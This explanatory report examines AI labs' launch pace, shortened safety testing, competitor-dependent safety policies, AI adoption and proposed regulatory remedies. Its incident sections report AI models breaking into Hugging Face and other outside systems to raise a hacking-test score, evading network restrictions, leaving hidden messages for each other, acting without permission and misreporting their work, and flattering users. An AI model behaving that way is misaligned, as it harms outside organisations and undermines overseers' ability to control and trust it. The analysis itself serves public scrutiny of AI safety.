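In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time much further. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) summarises the story, which drew on eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They had "just days" for evaluations that they said would normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* contrasts this with the six months allowed for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". According to the Financial Times, a GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous abilities had emerged only after two months.

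OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published days after the story, requires automated tests for every covered model and reserves slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, for cases where its safety advisers want more evidence. The framework also treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of it.

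Much of the fall in testing time per model was probably unavoidable once OpenAI released models more often. By Segreto's count, it launched a flagship model about every 35 days in 2026. If it tested each one for six months, it would have to test about five at once. Many of these models are modest updates of ones it has already tested. Total testing effort may therefore have grown while the time for each model shrank, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many hours it spends on testing.

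Outside testers have also complained publicly. METR, a non-profit evaluator, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and expected that more effort would bring out stronger performance from the model.

Longer testing would not always have helped. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later admitted that it had no specific test for flattery and that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. It said it had gone ahead because users in a trial liked the new version, and it did not cite competition as a reason.

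### Models released before their safety reports

AI companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model, but sometimes they publish it late or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | It had tested the model inside and outside the company before launch |
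| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | The release was "experimental", and safety testing had already taken place |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | A safety adviser said that xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

TechCrunch reported the two middle cases, and researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made to governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

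OpenAI published its GPT-4o report 87 days after the public began using the model. A late report doesn't prove that the testing was late, since a company can finish its tests and still need weeks to write them up. But until the report is out, customers have to take the company's word for what it tested, and nobody outside the company can object to the results before release.

### The warning before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

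Bloomberg Businessweek reports that days before Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, senior safety staff told Dario Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. At the time, competitors were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

Members of Anthropic's testing team, working with outside biosecurity experts, offered to go without sleep and finish testing within 72 hours. Amodei says he told them to take longer because they would not do a good job that way. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful".

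In this case a warning reached the person in charge and moved the launch date. But much of the story comes from Amodei, and the delay was short. The answer was reassuring, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have called off the launch after a bad one. The worry surfaced only days before release, which suggests the original schedule left little time to deal with surprises. The worry was only slightly premature, because Anthropic switched on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse three months later, for Claude Opus 4.

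### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both say in their written rules that rivalry may affect their safety policies. These rules are better evidence of a general effect than leaks and interviews, which reveal individual decisions.

The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company could adjust the level of safeguards it requires if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", which it says is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

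That last condition stops OpenAI from loosening its rules to its rival's level, but it would not stop the whole industry from moving towards that level. If every careful company had the same clause, each could loosen its rules until they were just stricter than those of the most careless one. The condition about overall risk does little to prevent this either. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and four other companies then loosen their rules. If each adds 0.3 percentage points, its share looks small beside 5 per cent, but together they add 1.2 points, more than the entire risk at the start.

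The framework also tells OpenAI's safety advisers to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models, when they judge whether the safeguards for a launch are good enough. It does not require OpenAI to announce this, so a competitor's conduct could affect an ordinary launch decision without the public knowing. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of how it handles the most serious risks.

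Anthropic changed its rules more openly. In 2023 it had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this promise with commitments the company would keep regardless of what other companies did, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally, arguing that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

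Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave Time magazine the same reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes him as saying that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan also said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", a remark Qi treats as an example of how a race affects a company's promises.

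The new policy still contains promises to delay models capable of dramatically speeding up AI research, but those promises depend on how competitors behave.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
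| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that people who worry about racing fear most. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* saying that even in cases its promises don't cover, it "would strongly consider pausing". The sentence is still in the July edition, but it is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

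How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, says the policy had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, confirm this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They write that the 2023 version allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version widened the exception to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections. They add that many people nevertheless took the pause promise as binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

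They disliked the new policy at first but came to see it as the more honest choice. Under the old rules, declaring a model dangerous could have forced Anthropic into costly protections or a pause, which gave it a reason not to. Anthropic also kept all its existing protections. They mainly worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises, without copying the regular risk reports it introduced in exchange.

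The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher, objecting in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that there is "no pre-deployment gate mechanism", so Anthropic can simply release a model. That is slightly too strong, since a designated officer must still approve relevant releases, though with no fixed standard to apply.

Frequent launches also make the old kind of rule harder to apply. Anthropic explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so these tests can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them is not enough to show that it is high. Laboratory studies could help, but "more powerful models are available by the time they're completed". Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers 30 days to comment on some of its risk reports, which is about the average gap between its flagship launches in 2026.

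### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic says it held back its first chatbot in 2022, at the start of the AI boom, to do safety research. Reuters' account, carried by The Indian Express, suggests that the delay set the company back, since it spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. The delay did not keep chatbots off the market for long, because a rumour about the unreleased product led OpenAI to hurry out ChatGPT.

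OpenAI was more careful with GPT-4 than with ChatGPT. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. By then, some of the public had already used an early version, which Microsoft had been running in Bing for five weeks.

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice in April 2026 when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was ahead of its rivals' and the company chose not to sell it generally. The model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By September Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted users, as Rediff reports. Calling a product too dangerous to sell could also be seen as advertising, a suspicion that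 sceptics had raised about the industry's warnings a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Businessweek.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be counted as evidence on either side. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delayed parts of the release by several weeks. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "slowing things as needed" for the models after Astra.

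Astra still came out on 3 September, in the same three days as models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. Singh, in *OpenAI launches 'most intelligent' model, says it beat Anthropic*, describes the launch as an attempt to regain the lead. OpenAI had also changed the model's design, which reportedly cut costs but made its reasoning harder for people to read. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the reports were confused and the change was more limited than they implied. If Greenblatt is right, a few extra weeks of testing would not make up for the loss of readable reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, later found that Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks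 in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, and OpenAI confirmed it. The new model persisted longer on hard tasks, but it also acted without permission more often and was less truthful about what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

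OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a planned launch of a leading model because of test results. But OpenAI gave up fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra had just taken first place on Epoch AI's index and the company still released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, the day after the cancellation became public. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, describes the company's pace that month as "breakneck". A company can more easily skip a launch when it is ahead and has other products to release, so this case doesn't show whether one that had fallen behind and had nothing else ready would do the same.

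### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an alarming incident that did not involve a product launch. According to Axios, the models were trying to raise their score on a test of their hacking skills, and they also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training.

Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected.

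OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training got around its network restrictions on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had added precautions. OpenAI caught the problem much faster than in the summer, when, according to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, it found out only after the Hugging Face break-in that its models had been able to leave each other messages for months.

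None of these accounts attributes the break-ins to a launch date or a competitor. They show a different gap in safety work, which is that the tests were not secure. Spending more weeks on insecure tests could have made things worse. The pauses also followed accidents, so they are evidence that companies respond to accidents but not that they plan for them. Pausing the training of future models doesn't delay finished ones, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol four days after disclosing the September incident.

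In an August letter, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to keep their promises to pause AI development. He reminded OpenAI that it had said that if AI reached a critical level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI had halted only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Whether that kept the promise depends on whether those rules were strong enough, which OpenAI decided for itself.

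### Weighing the two lists

The evidence that AI companies hurried comes mostly from leaks, while the evidence that they showed restraint comes mostly from the companies themselves. People who leak are often unhappy with their employer, and staff who think the testing was adequate seldom contact reporters. Companies announce the launches they delay but rarely admit to having hurried. OpenAI also has many former employees who talk to journalists, so the large number of complaints about it does not prove that it is less careful than Meta or the Chinese laboratories, which have far fewer leaks. Epoch AI lists 59 launches by the five main American companies between January 2025 and mid-August 2026, and only a few of them appear in the evidence for either haste or restraint.

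The claim that OpenAI cut testing time is well supported by the company's own statements. A representative confirmed that GPT-4o's tests took a week, and OpenAI accepted in its answer to the Financial Times that testing had become shorter.

It is harder to show that companies made these cuts because of rivals. For ChatGPT and GPT-4o, journalists reported that executives wanted to get ahead of a particular competitor. Automation and more frequent releases explain at least part of the 2025 cuts. Releases may be more frequent because of rivalry, but investors and faster research would also speed them up. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies said in a 2026 petition that "intense competitive pressure" makes it impossible for one company to slow down alone. They know the industry well, but they were also arguing for a policy.

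The least certain step is whether shorter testing leads to harm. A good automated test may find in an hour what a person would miss in a month, so testing time alone doesn't show how many dangerous faults reach users. Nobody publishes a count of those faults.

Nobody can observe how a company would have launched a product without competitors. The closest substitute is a plan the company made before a competitor's move. Outsiders know of such a plan for ChatGPT from the recollections of unnamed people. They know the planned dates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Astra only roughly, and in those cases the companies changed their plans towards caution.

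### Records that would settle it

Four records for each important model would go a long way.

1. The date on which the company finished the version it released.

2. The planned release date, with every later change and the reason for it, lodged with an outsider when the company sets it.

3. The tests it planned, the tests it completed, and those it shortened or dropped, with the hours that people spent on them.

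4. The serious faults that emerged after release, and whether one of the dropped tests would have caught them.

A researcher could then compare launches that came soon after a rival's announcement with launches that did not. The most informative cases would be launches where the company moved the date after the announcement and dropped planned tests. Companies would object to revealing their schedules to competitors, but they could publish the records a year late, when most of the models would be out of date.

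Even with these records, a link between competitive pressure and dropped tests would be much quicker to detect than a link between pressure and serious faults. Suppose half of all launches are under pressure from a rival, and companies drop a planned test in 50 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. A study would need about 80 launches to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which would take a little over two years at the recent pace. If serious faults turned up after 20 per cent of the pressured launches and 10 per cent of the others, the study would need about 400 launches, or roughly 11 years.

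## Does a burst of launches speed up real-world use?

Doubling the number of launches doesn't necessarily make use spread twice as fast, because adoption can lag far behind release. A company can offer a new model to the whole world in an afternoon, but a hospital may need years to change how its doctors work. The pace of adoption matters because the harm a rushed model can do depends partly on how many people use it and what they trust it with.

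ChatGPT's growth offers a rough check. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT Has More Than 800 Million Weekly Active Users, Says Altman* (2025), and 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. It therefore gained about 30 million weekly users a month before October 2025 and about 33 million a month afterwards, a small change for a period in which flagship launches became much more frequent.

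Some new users may have chosen other chatbots, though. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini App Gains 350m Users in a Year to Pass 1bn* (2026). Chatbot use as a whole may have grown faster, but we can't tell by adding the two companies' figures, because one is weekly, the other is monthly, and many people use both products.

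### The case that adoption is slow

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy as much as electricity did, but over decades. Better models have to become useful products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor think each of these steps can only happen so fast.

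Safety is one limit on how fast real-world use can grow. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but that took over two decades because companies could expand each round only as far as was safe. Organisations also adopt AI slowly because much of what a firm knows is only in its employees' heads, so each firm has to work out for itself where AI fits. Rules can slow adoption further, for example by restricting the patient data that a hospital may share with an AI company.

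Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. Factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept everything else, including the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The gains came when owners gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of materials.

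Narayanan and Kapoor also object to counting users without counting hours. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues the opposite, that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. For example, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor answered such comparisons in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that Instagram was of little use until one's friends joined, and Netflix began with few titles and charged for them, so both were bound to start more slowly. They added that ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, which suggests that many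 of the first users were merely curious. But ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users within weeks of that reply, and curiosity alone can't explain that growth.

Narayanan and Kapoor at first dismissed the feeling that AI was arriving unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but they now think it has a real cause. In the 1990s, people had years to get used to the internet while computers got cheaper and websites multiplied. Each new AI ability, by contrast, reaches everyone at once, so people keep having to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that this has made adoption only slightly faster, but they offer no measurement.

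In a July 2026 talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Even then, he expects delays outside the laboratory to remain. New medicines, for example, would still need clinical trials.

According to Search Engine Journal's *MIT, Anthropic & OpenAI Sent The Same Warning* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly and messily than the industry assumes, even though his company sells AI to businesses.

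### When a launch reaches everyone at once

Slow organisations do not delay an update to a product that people already use. By August 2025, ChatGPT had offered reasoning models for nearly a year, but under 1 per cent of its free users chose one on a given day. With GPT-5, ChatGPT began switching to reasoning automatically. Within days, Altman said the share had risen to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly cite the earlier figure as evidence of slow adoption, but changing the default increased use more in a few days than nearly a year of availability had.

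Bhide's *AI addicts won't make better workers* describes how Google placed an "AI overview" above its ordinary search results. Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in July 2025 that these overviews already had more than 2 billion monthly users. Hardly any of them had decided to adopt AI. Bhide still finds the answers unreliable for simple questions, and someone who only wanted a list of websites may not think to check them.

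Programming interfaces spread new models less visibly. They let another company's software send a request to a model and use the answer, so a developer can often switch to a new model by editing one line. The customers of, say, an accounting program may never learn of the switch. Some developers request a name that always leads to the newest version, so they don't need to edit even that line.

Companies also retire old models. Wondrasek (2026) notes in *Multi-Model Month* that OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice. Users who relied on it had to switch to a newer model or leave ChatGPT.

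Launches therefore quickly change which model people use, but have much less effect on what they use AI for. This matters for safety because a fault in an update affects existing users on the first day. For example, the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o's responses too flattering reached people who had adopted ChatGPT long before.

### What businesses get from it

In May 2026, 62 per cent of people surveyed in the United States said they used generative AI, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* The true share may be higher, because people don't always notice AI inside other tools, such as spell checkers.

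Businesses have also tried AI widely, but few earn much from it. Onedio's *Yeni Motor, Eski Fabrika* ("New Engine, Old Factory"), a Turkish article from November 2026, cites research that found 89 per cent of organisations used AI in at least one area, but only 6 per cent owed at least 5 per cent of their operating profit to it. Use in one area can mean that the marketing department drafts adverts with a chatbot. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* cites a 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 37 per cent said AI made any contribution to operating profit.

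Onedio also reports that about three-quarters of the companies with strong results had redesigned their work around AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. This fits what happened with the factories and their motors, though well-run companies with money to spare may be better at both redesigning work and getting strong results.

In the OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence*, organisations that help firms adopt AI named uncertainty about returns as a big obstacle. They also said managers struggle to see how AI applies to their own problems and underestimate how much of the firm has to change. Other obstacles were a lack of skilled staff, poor data and unclear regulation. Releasing a better model would remove few of these obstacles.

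Another obstacle is that the models are unreliable. If an AI agent always completes the same 70 per cent of its tasks, a company can give it those and keep the rest, but if its failures are unpredictable, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

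AI companies are working on some of these obstacles. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Anthropic has set up a joint venture, Ode, to place its engineers in companies outside the technology industry, according to Mint's November 2026 column *Data-centre slowdown*. An engineer who rebuilds a bank's payment system around AI may do more for adoption there than several launches would.

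### Too many models to test

A careful buyer now needs longer to test a model than the industry takes to release the next one. Wondrasek estimates that a proper evaluation takes about four weeks, with some of the work overlapping. A company can re-run its own prompts in a day or two, but red-teaming takes at least a week. The slowest part is about 20 working days of "shadow testing", in which the new model answers real requests but customers never see its answers. GPT-5.5 came out seven days after Claude Opus 4.7, before anyone could have finished shadow testing the Anthropic model.

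Wondrasek writes for a company that supplies software engineers, which benefits if the problem looks hard. But by Segreto's count, a flagship model came out about every eight days in the first half of 2026, so any buyer that needed four weeks to test each one would always have three or four evaluations under way.

Outside reviewers have the same problem. In October 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #192* that the announcement "largely invalidates" his review of Argon and its safety documents, although nobody outside Google could try Carbon yet. Public scrutiny of a model is less useful if it comes after most readers have moved on.

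Buyers don't have to test every new model, since its arrival doesn't make the old one worse. According to Wondrasek, OpenAI promised to keep GPT-5.4 available for at least 12 months after GPT-5.5 arrived. Skipping a model can also save money. Suppose testing and switching cost a company £40,000 and the new model saves it £10,000 a month. The company gains £80,000 if it keeps the model for a year, but loses £10,000 if it switches again after three months. The more often better models arrive, the more launches a sensible buyer will skip.

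Other buyers switch at once. Wondrasek cites a review that found developers split after GPT-5.5 came out, with some teams moving immediately and others staying with Opus 4.7. When a team moves without testing, its customers discover the faults. Frequent launches may plausibly encourage this kind of careless buying, but nobody seems to have counted how many teams do it.

### Disappointed customers

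The technology scholar Lee Vinsel argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) that hype persuades people to try a technology, but they keep using it only if it works for them. He thinks people have so far adopted generative AI in an ordinary, even boring way, by watching enthusiasts and then copying what proves useful.

A launch that leads companies to buy too early can therefore slow adoption later. In his July talk, Narayanan said that many companies that rushed to automate their work with agents had run into limits, costs and even legal liability, for example when an agent deleted live data. Managers who have been through that will probably want more evidence next time. In extreme cases a whole field can slow down, as gene therapy did after 1999.

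The well-publicized disappointments of 2025 have not so far reduced total use of AI, and the Stanford figures rose steadily up to May 2026. Failures may instead change how people use AI. Narayanan expects agents that work alongside people to do better for now than agents that replace them. A launch can also disappoint commentators while increasing use, as GPT-5 did.

### Companies use their models first

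An AI company's own staff can start using a model weeks or months before customers do, and they need no sales team or procurement process. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the first outside partners did. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic offered it to roughly 150 more organisations, but still not to the public, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been using the model for more than three months.

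Postponing a model's public release does not postpone its use inside the company. If staff begin using a model in January and the company moves the release from March to June, the public avoids the model's faults for three more months, but the company's own systems are still exposed to them from January. The delay could even prolong a danger inside the company if outside users would have found a fault in April.

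The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during an internal test. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. An agent inside an AI company may also have access to code and computers that customers cannot reach.

Internal use can speed up research too. According to the Mint column, AI companies are using AI to improve their unreleased models. The column contrasts OpenAI's 722 manuscripts on 377 unsolved mathematics questions with the chatbot at the columnist's bank, which still cannot sort out a transfer. If a company delays releases but continues research, the gap between what its staff can use and what the public can see will grow.

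### Which risks follow which date

Narayanan and Kapoor exempt deliberate misuse from their own argument. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2026), they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. A criminal can try a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital under attack may take months to install a security update. Because attackers can keep pace with releases and many defenders cannot, a burst of launches can widen the gap between them.

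Narayanan and Kapoor think the outcome depends on whether each new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI as an ordinary tool but reaches a similar practical conclusion, that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. Giving defenders a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is one way to offset the attackers' advantage.

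| Risk | When exposure begins | What postponing a public release does |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and other deliberate misuse | At release | Delays it, and helps defenders if they get access first |
| A fault in an update to a popular product | At release, because the users are already there | Delays it, and leaves time to find the fault |
| Errors in work that businesses hand over to AI, and lost jobs | As adoption spreads, often much later | Very little |
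| Agents that escape their controls or damage the company's own systems | When staff start using or testing the model | Nothing, unless the company restricts internal use as well |

If hackers steal a model that a company has restricted to its staff, they can misuse it as if the company had released it. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company therefore protects the public only while the company's security holds.

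## What could slow launches down or keep them apart?

Slowing launches down does not necessarily keep them apart. If every company had to wait 30 days longer, two models due on the same day would still come out together. Most proposals try to slow launches or make products safer before release, and some would bunch launches more tightly.

### What a company can do alone

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect the race between AI companies. The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) reports that the forecasters expected less racing if OpenAI waited another six months or publicised the launch more quietly than it had GPT-3's. Either choice gives rivals less to react to, because rivals learn from a launch what is possible and what customers want.

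OpenAI did not wait the six months. It also conceded in the system card that recent releases had shown a quiet launch may have little effect when anyone can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT is one example, since OpenAI had introduced it only as a "research preview". OpenAI didn't publish the forecasters' numbers and called the method experimental, so the forecasts are only informed opinion about what might have happened.

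Staged release has been used more, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government. The usual aim is to let defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models how long a company should keep a model from attackers after giving it to defenders. Each extra day protects more systems but costs the company a fixed amount, so at some point waiting longer is not worth it. The paper estimates that the best window for Claude Mythos Preview is about 168 days. Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, after 63 days.

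The main objection to withholding a model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, is that it delays only people who have no other route to the same ability. If attackers need three months on average to find a substitute, while hospitals and small firms need a year, and substitutes turn up at a steady random rate, then 63 per cent of the attackers will have one after three months, but only 22 per cent of the defenders. Immediate release would then help the defenders more. The paper does not conclude that companies should release everything, because release also arms opportunists who would have been slow to find a substitute, and some losses are irreversible.

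Critics also point to past false alarms. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over fears of fake news and spam. GPT-2 looks primitive today, but the caution did little harm, since OpenAI released the full version nine months later.

Competition makes staged release harder to sustain. In Qi's model, a company that limits access gives up part of its first-mover advantage, so the larger that advantage, the shorter the limited stage.

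### Thirty days with the government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 gave staged release official backing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release, which would go first to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together.

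All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden think companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts. They report that some commentators consider the voluntary approach too weak, while others fear it will lead to stricter rules. Within days, Amodei argued that testing for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

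The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the tests, but the government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 after three weeks. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, which were worried about cybersecurity. Altman told staff on 24 June that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during the preview. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 15 days after Altman's announcement.

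The request covered only OpenAI, so the review moved only that company's launch date, and the new date happened to be the same as Meta's. xAI and Moonshot also launched models within a week of GPT-5.6.

Reviews of different lengths can create clusters. Two companies that finish their models five days apart will launch on the same day if the first review takes 30 days and the second takes 25. To keep launches apart, an agency would have to assign launch dates, as airports assign landing slots, and the order does not provide for that.

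### A minimum standard

Preemption is profitable only if a company can release an unfinished product, and a minimum standard prevents this. In the two-company race described earlier, the first company releases after 0.57 years, when quality is 0.43. If a regulator banned any product with a quality below 0.83, neither company could release before 1.79 years, so neither would gain by stopping work early. Each would earn 0.29 instead of 0.23, so companies can be sincere when they ask for regulation that binds them all.

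With these numbers, any standard above about 0.55 would also make both companies launch on the same day, as they do when both are waiting for the same chip. The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna, which had to meet the same fixed standard, received authorisation a week apart.

Qi compares a standard with other remedies, assuming that the first company gets 70 per cent of the market and that money a year from now is worth about 10 per cent less than money today.

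| Rule | First release, in years | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| A tax equal to the harm the product is expected to do | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Promises to wait that neither company can break | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| The best minimum standard | 2.64 | 0.93 |

The tax only partly works because it makes a bad product less profitable without removing the reward for being first.

The standard comes out best partly because the model's regulator can measure quality exactly and knows how much harm each level of quality does, which real regulators can't do. Qi notes that the European Union has struggled to agree on technical standards for its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may only delay launches. Anthropic has the same difficulty with its own tests for biological risk. A company can also release first in a country without the standard.

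A regulator can argue that it doesn't need to measure everything. For example, anyone could check whether the vaccine makers had completed their two months of follow-up. An AI standard could require outside testers to attack a system for a set number of days, and the company to fix every serious fault before release. That would not guarantee safety, but a company could not skip it to beat a rival.

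### Would a compulsory delay make products worse?

Qi claims that a compulsory delay backfires. If two companies must each declare their model finished, freeze it, and wait for a period Δ before release, Qi concludes that both would declare their models finished earlier by exactly Δ. They would then release worse products on the same date as before. If this were right, it would count against every waiting period in which reviewers need a frozen model.

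The proof does not support it. A company that finishes first, at time a, earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × q(a) × α

A company that lets its rival go first earns the old follower's payoff multiplied by e^(−rΔ), because its income also arrives later by Δ. The preemption date is when the leader's and follower's payoffs are equal. Both payoffs contain this factor, so it cancels out. Qi's appendix divides by the factor and correctly recovers the original condition, whose solution is the original date. The next line nevertheless moves the finishing date earlier by Δ.

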